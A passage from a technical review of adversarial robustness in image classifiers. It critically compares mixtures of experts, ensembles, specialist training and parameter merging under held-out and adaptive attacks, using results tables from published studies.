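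- FGSM with a limit of 0.03 reduced the PGD-trained ResNet-18 to 41.5%, while 100-step PGD with a slightly larger limit left it at 58.1%. PGD could have used the FGSM images, so it should have done at least as much damage. The same reversal occurs for all the other defended baselines.

The mixture does not show this reversal, and it did much better than the baselines under FGSM, with 74.8% at a limit of 0.03. So the advantage may well be real, but 64.2% probably overestimates robust accuracy. AutoAttack would be an obvious next test. The 100-step attacks search the same set of changes as the training attack, only for longer, although *Divided We Fall* describes them as unseen.

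### Comparisons at equal size

Together, the nine experts in *Divided We Fall* use about nine times the parameters and computation of the single network they beat, so a wider network, or nine generalists with averaged outputs, might have done as well. Zhang and colleagues compare their mixtures only with other mixtures, and the ordinary ResNet-18 in *Robust Experts* has far fewer total parameters than the mixtures with many experts.

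AdvMoE had better baselines. Its full-size ordinary network contains the channels of both experts, so it has about as many parameters as the mixture. The small network is the size of one path and uses nearly the same computation, apart from the routers. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Network | Computation per image (billions of operations) | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full size | 0.54 | 50.1% | 44.7% |
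| ResNet-18, one path | 0.14 | 48.1% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-18, AdvMoE | 0.15 | 51.8% | 45.1% |
| Wide ResNet, full size | 5.25 | 51.8% | 45.1% |
| Wide ResNet, one path | 1.31 | 50.7% | 44.1% |
| Wide ResNet, AdvMoE | 1.75 | 55.7% | 45.9% |

With equal parameter counts, the gain mostly disappeared under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. For the wide network it fell from 4.0 points under PGD to 0.8 under AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-100 the AutoAttack gains were 0.1 and 0.2 points. Under PGD, the full-size network scored highest in three of the twelve combinations of dataset and architecture. Hard routing may have made PGD too weak here as well, since PGD relies on gradients and one of AutoAttack's four methods does not.

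The gain is better supported when the models compared use similar computation. Under AutoAttack, the ResNet-18 mixture beat the small network by 2.9 points with 7% more computation. The wide mixture led by 1.8 points but used 34% more. A version with smaller experts used 0.94 billion operations and still reached 54.0% under PGD, ahead of the small wide network, which used 1.31 billion. AdvMoE therefore offers roughly the robustness of a full-size network with about a third of the computation at inference, but it takes longer to train. The transformer results of Puigcerver and colleagues fit the same pattern.

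## Image experiments with attack types left out of training

Few studies of mixtures test them on attacks left out of the training of every component, including the gate. Studies of single networks do this more often, so they provide the baseline for judging whether specialist models help.

### Single networks trained on one attack

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 networks that other groups had pre-trained on large image collections. The researchers trained each network further on six datasets of roughly 1,000 to 7,000 images each, using only $l_\infty$ noise. The new perturbations at test time were $l_1$ and $l_2$ noise, blur, snow, JPEG compression and most of the other everyday distortions. Brightness and contrast changes were not entirely new, because training randomly varied both.

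The study sums each model's accuracy over six datasets and five conditions (clean images, three kinds of noise, and everyday distortions), for a maximum score of 30. The best model, a convolutional network in the largest size class (80 to 90 million parameters), scored 19.79, an average accuracy of 66%. The highest-ranked network with 25 to 30 million parameters averaged 55%, and the highest-ranked with 5 to 10 million averaged 53%. On two datasets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite photographs, the best models were more than 80% accurate in every condition. This suggests that a single network trained on one attack type can resist several others, at least on some datasets.

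These figures depend on thorough training. When the researchers updated the whole network for only 5 passes through the data instead of 50, the best average was 26%. When they updated only the final layer, it was 30%. The choice of loss also mattered. Ordinary adversarial training did worse overall than TRADES, a method that minimises

$$L = \ell_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \beta\, \ell_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big).$$

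The first term of the TRADES loss rewards correct labels on clean images, and the second penalises any difference between predictions on the clean and attacked versions. The advantage of TRADES grew with network size.

Models that did well under one kind of perturbation usually did well under the others. The rank correlation between conditions averaged 0.80 over all models, 0.85 for large ones and 0.61 for small ones. The study averages absolute values, so a strong inverse relationship would also have counted as a high correlation. The result is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that stronger $l_\infty$ training reduced robustness to held-out attacks, because they strengthened the training attack on one kind of network, whereas the correlation here compares different architectures, losses and pre-training methods. Better pre-training can improve robustness to many perturbations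 at once, while stronger noise in training can improve one kind of robustness and reduce another.

A large pre-trained network is therefore a strong alternative to a mixture, but most image studies of mixtures compare them with a ResNet-18 or similar network trained from scratch.

### When a new attack resembles an old one

Some attacks with different names leave very similar traces. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, trained a detector to tell clean photographs of faces from attacked ones. It builds on CLIP, which other researchers had pre-trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The detector adjusts CLIP's image features with a small trainable adapter, learns a text prompt for each of the two labels, and takes a weighted average of the two parts' scores.

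The researchers trained it on clean images and one type of attack at a time, then tested it on eight types. All eight use gradients, and most are close relatives of FGSM and PGD, with additions such as momentum or a random starting point. TIFGSM is a version of FGSM designed to keep working when the image shifts slightly. TIPIM, the least typical of the eight, creates a mask that hides a person's identity from face-recognition systems. The table gives the detector's accuracy for four of the training attacks:

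| Training attack | FGSM | PGD | TIFGSM | TIPIM | TIPIM at another strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.95% | 99.80% | 98.39% | 94.47% | 99.67% |
| PGD | 99.84% | 99.82% | 99.23% | 96.51% | 99.67% |
| TIFGSM | 98.45% | 98.33% | 99.78% | 99.09% | 99.91% |
| TIPIM | 98.84% | 98.13% | 99.34% | 99.50% | 99.85% |

Transfer between FGSM and PGD was nearly perfect, as expected, since both attacks use the same kind of gradient to decide how to change each pixel. Detectors trained on either attack were weakest against TIPIM. Training on TIFGSM almost closed this gap, which suggests that TIFGSM and TIPIM produce similar patterns.

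Accuracy understates the gap. The paper also reports macro-F1, which weights clean and attacked images equally, and the FGSM-trained detector scored only 84.4% on TIPIM by this measure. The two figures are consistent if about 7% of the test images were clean and almost all the errors were missed attacks. In that case, a detector that flagged every image as attacked would have been 93% accurate, and the FGSM-trained detector missed about 6% of TIPIM images, compared with about 0.2% of PGD images.

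The last column shows that the FGSM-trained detector caught nearly all the TIPIM images when Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests at a second perturbation strength. The two limits were 5/255 and 10/255, but it is unclear from the paper which results belong to which limit. The detector's weakness against TIPIM therefore depended at least as much on the strength of the attack as on its type.

The study does not show whether combining the adapter and the prompt helps against new attacks. It compares the combined detector with its parts only after training on all eight attack types. Accuracy on TIPIM was then 99.80% for the combination, 99.77% for the adapter alone and 99.44% for the prompt alone. The attacks did not target the detector itself.

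### Specialists outside their own attack type

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)*, built an early mixture for attack types that differ more. They trained separate ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, $l_2$ noise, $l_\infty$ noise, artificial fog and artificial snow. They used two strengths of each kind of noise and weather, which makes nine experts if each setting has its own. Another ResNet-18 serves as a soft gate. After training the experts, they froze all but each expert's final layer and trained these layers together with the gate, alternating between attacks on the complete system.

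The gate was thus trained on every attack type in the test, so the full mixture was never tested on a held-out type. The study also tried attack algorithms not used in training, including RayS, which needs only the system's final labels. But RayS searches for noise within the same limits, so it is not a new type of attack.

The individual specialists are more informative, because the study tested each one on attack types left out of its training. The "average" generalist in the table trained on the mean loss over all attack types, and the "worst-case" generalist trained on whichever type caused the highest loss.

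| Network | Clean | PGD, $l_2$ | PGD, $l_\infty$ | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.3% | 32.1% |
| $l_2$ specialist | 80.7% | 48.0% | 39.3% | 20.9% | 30.6% |
| $l_\infty$ specialist | 81.3% | 35.6% | 48.0% | 16.8% | 34.4% |
| Fog specialist | 87.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 88.4% | 48.6% |
| Snow specialist | 80.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 61.5% | 82.7% |
| Average generalist | 66.2% | 33.6% | 31.0% | 59.4% | 49.6% |
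| Worst-case generalist | 69.9% | 37.9% | 37.4% | 60.8% | 53.0% |
| Full mixture | 83.1% | 47.0% | 40.9% | 65.2% | 62.0% |

Robustness carried over between the two kinds of noise and between the two kinds of weather, but hardly at all from one group to the other. The weather specialists were right less than 1% of the time under PGD. Both noise specialists did much worse on foggy images than the undefended network, so their training had made them more vulnerable to fog.

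The effect of leaving out an attack type therefore depends on which specialists remain. Without a fog specialist, the system would still have a snow specialist that is right on 61.5% of foggy images. If only the two noise specialists remained, even a perfect router would be right on at most 20.9 + 16.8 = 37.7% of foggy images, and only if the two were never right about the same image. The undefended network is right on 40.3%.

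Xu and colleagues write that the mixture matches or sometimes beats the individual specialists on all types, but the weather results contradict this. On fog, the mixture reached 65.2%, 23 points below the fog specialist and only 4 points above the snow specialist, which had never trained on fog. The paper does not report the gate's weights, so the cause could be poor weighting or the changes to the experts' final layers. Either way, when a system loses this much on a type its gate has trained on, there is little reason to expect good weighting on a new one.

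The mixture beat both generalists in every column. However, it used about ten networks, while each generalist used one, and the generalists were unusually weak, with clean accuracies of 66.2% and 69.9%. In another study from the same year, generalists trained on three kinds of noise with similar methods reached 81% to 85%, although the limit on $l_2$ noise was half as large.

### Selecting a specialist by attack type

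Maini and colleagues argue that an attacker has to fool two stages if a classifier of attack types chooses the specialist. This is plausible for a known attack type, because $l_\infty$ noise must either defeat the $l_\infty$ specialist or resemble another type closely enough to reach a specialist that it can defeat more easily.

The figures from Xu and colleagues suggest that a type classifier is most valuable for attack types that differ a lot, which should also be the easiest to tell apart. Sending an image with $l_\infty$ noise to the $l_2$ specialist lowers the chance of a correct label from 48.0% to 39.3%, a loss of about 9 points. Sending a foggy image to a noise specialist lowers that chance by about 70 points. Attack types cannot always be told apart, since in the artificial task that Tramèr and Boneh use to define mutually exclusive perturbations, two types can produce identical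 inputs.

The two-stage argument fails when no specialist can handle the attack. If all the specialists are for noise, the type classifier can only send foggy images to one that handles them poorly, so the attacker does not need to fool it. *Robust CurveMoE* gives its router a wider choice of experts, but its threat models are still only $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ noise.

A gate without type labels may not separate the attacks at all. Besides the near-identical routing mentioned earlier, *RoME* reports that experts repeatedly learned features common to all the attacks. Such a mixture has no experts specialised by attack type, because every expert receives every type in similar proportions.

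The design tries to correct both problems. All the experts share one main network, and each adds a small adjustment to it. In the usual form of such an adjustment, a layer's weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W_j = W + B_j A_j,$$

where $B_j$ and $A_j$ are narrow matrices belonging to expert $j$. If $W$ has 512 rows and 512 columns, it contains 262,144 numbers. With $B_j$ only 8 columns wide and $A_j$ only 8 rows high, the adjustment needs 8,192 numbers, or about 3% as many. The shared matrix can hold the features that help against all attacks, which leaves the adjustments for features specific to one type. The gate uses both local and global features of the image, and an additional training objective encourages it to use different experts for different attacks.

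This structure has two possible advantages for held-out attacks. A wrong routing decision should do less harm than in a mixture of separate networks, because every expert still contains the shared part. Each expert also adds few parameters, so it is easier to compare the mixture with a generalist of nearly the same size. However, the gate has no training signal for an unknown attack. According to its abstract, *RoME* has better union accuracy and clean accuracy than earlier methods of training against several attacks, and is more robust to unseen threats. The abstract gives no figures and does not name the unseen threats, so the claim supports the general approach but is little evidence of how far the improvement extends.

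### Using specialists to train one network

Some methods use specialists only during training and end with a single network, which avoids the need to route a new attack. The earlier of the two methods described here is mutual adversarial training, from Liu, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Adversarial Training*. In its basic form, two networks train side by side against the same type of attack. The loss for network 1 is

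$$L_1 = (1-\alpha)\,\ell_C\big(p_1(x+\delta_1),\, y\big) + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_2(x)\,\|\,p_1(x+\delta_1)\big),$$

where $\delta_1$ is an attack on network 1, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' predicted probabilities. The first term is a classification loss on the attacked image. The second pulls the prediction towards what network 2 predicts for the clean image, because the attacked image might mislead network 2 as well. Network 2 has the same loss with the roles reversed. For CIFAR-10, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.6.

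Both networks in this version trained only on $l_\infty$ noise with a limit of 8/255, so they don't specialise in different attack types. The test does use attACKS left out of training, which are adversarial fog, elastic warping and Gabor noise (a pattern of fine stripes). The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. MART is a single-network method that uses the same classification loss on attacked images.

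| Training method | PGD, $l_\infty$ | Fog | Gabor noise | Elastic warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 49.5% | 40.6% | 69.5% | 51.3% |
| MART | 53.5% | 41.8% | 70.0% | 51.7% |
| Mutual training, network 1 | 57.2% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 56.7% |
| Mutual training, network 2 | 56.3% | 46.0% | 71.2% | 57.1% |

Mutual training improved accuracy over MART by 4 to 6 points on fog and warping, and by about 1 point on Gabor noise. Each network is the same size as the baselines at test time, but training two of them takes more computation. These gains show that training networks together can improve accuracy on new attacks even when all the networks train on the same attack. A design with specialists would need larger gains than these to show that specialisation itself was useful.

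The two networks also remained different. Network 1 was 63.5% accurate when the attack targeted network 2, compared with 57.2% when the attack targeted network 1 itself. This difference might make them useful in an ensemble, but the study tested them only separately.

The extended version adds specialists. With $M$ types of attack, Liu and colleagues train $M$ specialists and one generalist together. One form of the generalist's loss is

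$$L_0 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\ell_C\big(p_0(x+\delta_m),\, y\big) + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_m(x)\,\|\,p_0(x+\delta_m)\big)\Big].$$

For each attack type $m$, the generalist is trained on its own attacked image $x+\delta_m$ and to match specialist $m$'s prediction for the clean image. The specialists learn from the other networks in a similar way. A second form of the loss keeps only the attack that is most effective against the generalist. A third uses multi steepest descent (MSD), which combines all the attack types into one attack.

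The researchers trained specialists in $l_\infty$, $l_2$ and $l_1$ noise and compared each generalist with a network trained on the same three types without specialists. Union accuracy rose from 34.9% to 48.0% with the worst-case loss, from 40.6% to 45.9% with the average loss, and from 47.0% to 47.7% with MSD. The 13-point gain in the abstract is over the weakest baseline. The best network with specialists (48.0%) was only one point better than the best without (47.0%). The baselines also came from another research team, so the training procedures may have differed in other ways. Since the generalist trained on all three types, none of these scores measures robustness to a new type.

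The same table includes networks trained on a single norm. The one trained on $l_\infty$ noise was 57.3% accurate under $l_2$ attacks, close to the 61.6% of a network trained on $l_2$ noise, but only 16.0% accurate under $l_1$ attacks. The size of the changes to each value helps to explain this. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an $l_2$ change of length 0.5, spread evenly, alters each by only 0.009, well within the $l_\infty$ training limit of 0.03. An $l_1$ attacker with a limit of 12 can change twelve values from fully dark to fully bright, which is far outside the $l_\infty$ limit. So $l_2$ noise can be held out of training and still overlap heavily with the training attack.

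### Merging the parameters of specialists

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, combine the specialists' parameters directly. In its largest version, one learner trains on clean images, one on $l_\infty$ noise and one on $l_2$ noise. All have the same architecture as a fourth, "global" network, which is the only one the builder keeps. Training takes 120 passes through the data and works as follows:

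1. Each learner updates its parameters $\theta_a$ on its own task, with its own learning rate and other settings.
2. After each batch, the global parameters $\theta_g$ move slightly towards a weighted average of the learners' parameters: $\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\sum_a \gamma_a \theta_a$. The weights $\gamma_a$ add up to 1.
3. From the 75th pass onwards, every learner restarts from the global parameters once every five passes.

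Averaging parameters is not the same as averaging outputs. Suppose a model has one parameter and outputs its square. For parameters 0 and 2, the average parameter is 1 and gives the output 1, but the average of the two outputs (0 and 4) is 2. For parameters 0.9 and 1.1, the two results are 1 and 1.01. Merging therefore works best if the learners stay close together, which is why they restart from shared parameters. If $\theta_g$ is a simple weighted average of the learners' parameters, the appendix of the paper gives the bound

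$$\Big\| f_{\theta_g}(x) - \sum_a \gamma_a f_{\theta_a}(x) \Big\| \;\le\; M \sum_a \gamma_a \,\|\theta_a - \bar\theta\|^2,$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the previous set of global parameters and $M$ limits how sharply the output curves as the parameters change. When the right-hand side is small, the merged network behaves like an average of the learners with fixed weights, at the cost of running only one network.

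Tramèr and Boneh warned that an average of two specialists may be robust to neither attack. *Generalist++* may avoid this because its learners do not stay specialised for long. In the default schedule, all the weight starts on the $l_\infty$ learner and moves to the others only late in training, so when the learners first restart, the other two probably begin from parameters that are already robust to $l_\infty$ noise. Some specialisation between restarts helped, but only when the learners were merged regularly. Restarting on every pass gave lower clean accuracy and $l_2$ robustness than restarting every five passes, and restarting every seven also reduced performance slightly.

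The paper calculates "union" robustness by averaging the accuracies under $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ AutoAttack. For a ResNet-18 merged from the $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ learners, these were 46.2% and 65.1%, so the paper reports a union figure of 55.7%. The true union accuracy, which counts only images classified correctly under both attacks, cannot exceed 46.2%.

Two of the paper's tests use perturbations absent from training. The version with only a clean learner and an $l_\infty$ learner never trained on $l_2$ noise, and none of the versions trained on the distortions in CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which are copies of the standard test sets with effects such as blur and changed brightness. For each merged ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues also report a network of the same size that trained jointly on the same types of image:

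| Held-out test | Clean and $l_\infty$, joint | Clean and $l_\infty$, merged | $l_\infty$ and $l_2$, joint | $l_\infty$ and $l_2$, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l_2$ AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | 55.0% | 58.1% | in training | in training |
| $l_2$ AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | 25.9% | 34.2% | in training | in training |
| Distortions, CIFAR-10-C | 75.2% | 77.7% | 74.0% | 76.4% |
| Distortions, CIFAR-100-C | 42.5% | 48.5% | 43.1% | 47.4% |

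The merged network did better in every case, and the same was true with a larger network. Its advantage over other single-network methods on held-out $l_2$ noise was less consistent. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES reached 58.0%, against 58.1% for the merged network. With the larger network, the best alternative was slightly ahead, at 59.7% against 59.0%. On CIFAR-100, the merged networks led the best alternatives trained without $l_2$ noise by about 3 points. On ImageNet, merging raised accuracy under $l_2$ AutoAttack from 57.3% to 58.7% for one architecture and lowered it from 62.3% to 62.1% for the other.

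Part of the gain on distorted images reflects better accuracy on clean ones. The version with three learners was 88.0% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 77.8% on distorted ones. Ordinary adversarial training gave 84.3% and 75.2%, so the three-learner version's lead was larger on clean images. Friendly adversarial training, a single-network method, is a fairer comparison because its clean accuracy was almost the same (87.7%). It reached 75.9% on distorted images, about 2 points below the three-learner version.

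The researchers attribute the three-learner version's success on distortions to its having more learners. But it beat the version with only clean and $l_\infty$ learners by less than 0.6 points on every distortion benchmark, so the third learner contributed little. Some baseline results are also hard to believe. For example, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with MSD fell from 82.9% on clean images to 45.8% on distorted ones, while with joint training on the same two norms using an average loss, accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 74.0%.

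### Which comparisons are fair

The table lists what each part of these systems trained on and which attack types were genuinely new. The last column covers the closest generalist in the same study, or the closest single network where there were no specialists.

| System | Seen in training | Held out from every part | Equal data and size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Guide to Robust Generalization* | $l_\infty$ noise | $l_1$ and $l_2$ noise, most everyday distortions | No combined classifier to compare |
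| Detector of Zhang and colleagues | Clean faces and one attack type | The other seven types, many closely related | No held-out comparison with its parts |
| Xu and colleagues | Experts: one type each, or clean images. Gate and final layers: all types | None for the full mixture | No, about ten networks against one |
| *RoME* | Several types of norm-limited noise, for gate and experts | "Unseen threats", not named in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract |
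| Liu and colleagues, two networks | $l_\infty$ noise for both | Fog, Gabor noise, elastic warping | Yes at test time, but with more training computation |
| Liu and colleagues, with specialists | Specialists: one norm each. Generalist: all three | None | Yes at test time, but with baselines from another team |
| *Generalist++*, clean and $l_\infty$ | One learner for each | $l_2$ noise, distortions | Yes |
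| *Generalist++*, $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ | One learner for each | Distortions | Yes |
| *Generalist++*, all three | One learner for each | Distortions | No joint baseline on all three |

The two versions of *Generalist++* with two learners provide the best evidence on narrow and broad training, because the merged and joint networks match in size and in the types of data they use. However, the global network is a running average of parameters over time, which Wang and colleagues note can substantially improve both clean accuracy and robustness. They don't say whether the joint baselines were averaged in the same way, so some of the 2 to 8 points in the table above may come from averaging over time rather than from specialisation. Adding a running average to the joint baselines would settle this.

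These results also concern a single network with no gate. They suggest that training learners on separate tasks and merging them regularly can be a good way to produce a generalist, but they provide no evidence that choosing between specialists at test time works on a new attack. The distortion benchmarks use fixed distortions that nobody adjusted to fool the classifier, so they are easier than a new attack by a determined opponent.

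The claim in the *RoME* abstract is the only held-out result these studies report for a mixture that chooses between specialists. The mixture of Xu and colleagues would suit a test that holds out each attack type in turn. Holding out fog, for example, would show whether the gate sends foggy images to the snow specialist, and whether that specialist classifies them better than a generalist does.

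## Attacks designed against the combination itself

A combined classifier can withstand standard attacks without being robust. Top-1 routing hides gradients that PGD uses, and an attack prepared on another network may fool a few members and leave the rest disagreeing. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, call an attacker who ignores the defence "static". An adaptive attacker can include the gate or the vote in the loss that the attack optimises.

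### An ensemble of class specialists

Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, noticed that when FGSM fools a network, it mostly moves images from one class into the same few wrong classes. They used 5,000 attacked training images to find these confusions. For each class, they put the labels that cover at least 80% of its confusions in one subset and the remaining labels in a second. They then trained one specialist on the clean images from each subset, which gives 20 specialists for ten classes. They added a generalist trained on all ten classes and called the ensemble "specialists+1".

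Each class belongs to one subset of every pair, so ten specialists and the generalist can vote for it. If all eleven do, the system averages their outputs. Otherwise it averages the outputs of all 21 networks, and its confidence drops because ten of them never trained on the leading class. Suppose those ten give that class a probability of 0, ten others give it a probability of 1, and the last ranks another label slightly higher. The average is then at most 0.5 (10.5/21). Rejecting inputs with a confidence below 0.5 therefore comes close to requiring a unanimous vote.

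Abbasi and Gagné tested this on images they had built to fool a separate network, using FGSM and two other methods. On MNIST, specialists+1 gave low confidence to most of the attacked images it misclassified, while a single network and an ensemble of five generalists stayed more confident. No member had trained on attacked images. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, although confidence also fell on some clean images. The attacks on both datasets were static, since they were built without taking the ensemble into account.

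Later that year, He and colleagues attacked specialists+1 directly on MNIST. They gave each image $x$ a random wrong label $y^*$ as its target and searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimised

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \sum_{j\,:\,y^* \in U_j} J\big(F_j(x'),\, y^*\big).$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second sums a penalty $J$ over every network $F_j$ whose label subset $U_j$ contains the target, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. On every image, the attack made the generalist and all the relevant specialists vote for the target, so the ensemble gave the wrong answer with the highest possible confidence.

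The search had no fixed limit on distance, so its perfect success rate is less informative than the size of the changes. The changes had an average $l_2$ length of 2.50, 81% more than for a single network. The ensemble made the attack harder, but probably by less than the 81% suggests, because the figure for the single network appears to come from attacks that could produce any wrong label. The 33 attacks that targeted a commonly confused class needed changes averaging only 1.86, although the specialists were built around those confusions.

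He and colleagues also combined three detectors of adversarial images and raised an alarm if any of them did. On CIFAR-10, evading all three took an $l_2$ change of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for a network without detectors. The increase was small partly because the detectors shared weaknesses. Images built to evade one detector also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. Even where this transfer was low, an attacker could include all three detectors in one loss.

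### Ensembles of transformed images

Training each member on images altered in a different way, such as by rotation or compression, is another way to make members disagree. *ATHENA* (2020) trains many such networks and combines their outputs, for example by majority vote, on the theory that individually weak defences can complement each other.

*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) re-tested a design of this type on MNIST, with a pool of 72 transformations. It separated the 14 reversible ones (shifts, flips and rotations) from the 58 irreversible ones, such as added noise. If a transformation is reversible, the attacker can build the attack on the transformed image and then undo the transformation to get an input for the whole ensemble.

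For their simpler attack, the researchers measured how often attacks on each member transferred to the others, then attacked the ensemble through the member with the highest rate. PGD attacks transferred 60% of the time on average, and 77% of the time from the network trained on images shifted up and to the left. Attacks like these reduced the reversible ensemble's accuracy to 33% on average.

DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, transferred only about 2% of the time. A tester who tried DeepFool on one member would have concluded that the ensemble was very robust. But Liao and colleagues used DeepFool to reduce the ensemble's accuracy to around 20% by building perturbations for all the members that were still correct, combining the perturbations and repeating the process.

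Ensembles with irreversible transformations kept around 50% accuracy under PGD, and adding more members made little difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that the limited robustness comes from the transformations, not the number of networks. Neither of their adaptive attacks works on these ensembles, so they used transferred attacks instead. This weaker test may explain some of the apparent advantage.

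Later ensembles have had similar problems. *CARE* (2024), an evaluation framework for security applications, reports that an adaptive attack easily defeats a simple ensemble defence, and proposes adversarial training with optimised ensemble weights as a remedy. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines an image defence that had scored well under AutoAttack. An unlimited attack that started from a blank image and targeted "cat" had also produced cat-like features, suggesting that the defence's gradients were informative. A stronger adaptive attack nevertheless showed that the defence was not highly robust.

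### Choosing a member at random

A randomised ensemble picks one member for each input, with fixed probabilities, so the attacker cannot know which network will answer. If member $f_i$ has probability $\alpha_i$, the expected accuracy on an altered image is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathbb{1}\big[f_i(x+\delta) = y\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the member is right and 0 otherwise. The usual adaptive attack runs PGD on the members' average loss, which sounds reasonable because it takes account of the randomness. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that it can miss successful attacks even on linear classifiers.

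For two linear classifiers, this attack is equivalent to attacking a third classifier that mixes their coefficients and may not belong to the ensemble. Suppose the first classifier depends only on one pixel, the second depends only on another, and each gives the true label a lead of 0.9. The attacker can change the input by an $l_2$ distance of 1. Changing both pixels by 0.71 maximises the average loss, but it leaves both leads at 0.19 and fools neither classifier. Changing one pixel by 1 gives a lower average loss but fools one classifier, so the system is wrong half the time.

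Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, takes each member of the ensemble in turn and looks for a change to the input that would fool it while building on the changes made so far. It keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. For binary linear classifiers, they prove that ARC always finds a successful change if one exists and every member classified the original input correctly.

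They then tested pairs of networks in which the first had ordinary adversarial training and the second had trained on attacks against the first. The table gives robust accuracy under $l_\infty$ noise, with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet:

| Network | First network alone, PGD | Random pair, average-loss attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
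| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Under the older average-loss attack, the pair seems about 10 to 15 points better than a single network, but under ARC it is 3 to 5 points worse. This comparison does not depend on using a stronger attack against the pair, because under ARC the system was also most accurate when it always chose the first network. Adding ten random restarts to the average-loss attack, which should make it stronger, raised the ResNet-20 pair's accuracy from 61.1% to 63.0%, because the restarts found input changes that had a higher average loss but fooled fewer members.

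Dbouk and Shanbhag also built a random ensemble from three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that encourages members to have different weaknesses. Each network was about 87% accurate on attacks against the others but almost 0% accurate on attacks against itself. Choosing among the three at random gave 43.4% accuracy under the average-loss attack and 14.9% under ARC. A single change could still fool several members, even though attacks transferred poorly between them.

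### Steering inputs to the wrong specialist

In a mixture, the attacker can also try to choose which expert handles the input. *Robust CurveMoE* provides an unusually clear test of this because it varies how much its experts specialise in different norms.

The method starts with one network trained against $l_1$ noise, with parameters $\theta_1$, and one trained against $l_\infty$ noise, with parameters $\theta_2$. It joins them by a curve in parameter space:

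$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\omega + t^2\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Every value of $t$ gives a complete network. The endpoints stay fixed, and training adjusts only the bend $\omega$, using whichever of $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ noise is most damaging at randomly chosen points on the curve. Networks near each end best resist noise in that end's norm, while resistance to $l_2$ noise peaks in between. The method updates only the 30% of the bend's parameters with the largest initial gradients, which cuts the curve's training time by about 36% with little loss of accuracy.

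From this curve, the researchers choose a specialist for clean images and one for each norm. By default, the finished mixture has four versions of only the three layers most sensitive to attacks. Each of these layers has its own top-1 router, and all inputs share the remaining layers. A final round of training adjusts the experts and routers together on clean images and all three kinds of noise.

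The next table compares the mixture with two single networks. MSD trains one network on all three norms, and ERMC is an earlier method based on connecting robust networks by a curve. The union accuracy covers all three norms and is measured with AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, union | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 54.7% | 15.2% | 69.9% | 35.8% |
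| ERMC | 55.7% | 15.9% | 67.2% | 37.5% |
| *Robust CurveMoE* | 58.3% | 18.2% | 73.6% | 39.7% |

The mixture leads by a little over 2 points of union accuracy on both datasets. Using five mixture layers instead of three raised its union accuracy to 19.5% and 42.9%, and using seven gave no further gain. The mixture stores extra versions of some layers, so the models compared are not equal in size. Its training also included all three norms, so none of them was an unseen attack type.

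The researchers then designed an $l_\infty$ attack aimed at the $l_1$ specialist, which should be the worst expert to receive such an image. Its objective is

$$L_{\text{target}} = L_{\text{cls}} + 0.8\,L_{\text{rt}}.$$

Raising $L_{\text{cls}}$ makes the $l_1$ specialist misclassify the image, and raising $L_{\text{rt}}$ makes the router more likely to select that specialist.

How much damage this can do depends on which networks qualify as experts. For each sampled point on the curve, the researchers take the network's lowest validation accuracy over the three norms:

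$$A_{\text{rob}}(t) = \min\{A_1(t),\, A_2(t),\, A_\infty(t)\}.$$

A network qualifies only if this figure is within a set tolerance of the best on the curve. If the best is 40%, a network needs at least 38% under every norm with a tolerance of 2 points, but only 30% with a tolerance of 10. A looser tolerance therefore allows more specialised experts.

| Tolerance | ImageNet-100, $l_\infty$ AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, attack on routing and expert | CIFAR-100, $l_\infty$ AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, attack on routing and expert |
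|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 42.0% | 38.2% | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| 5 points | 42.9% | 31.8% | 21.5% | 10.0% |
| 10 points | 47.5% | 15.7% | 22.3% | 9.7% |

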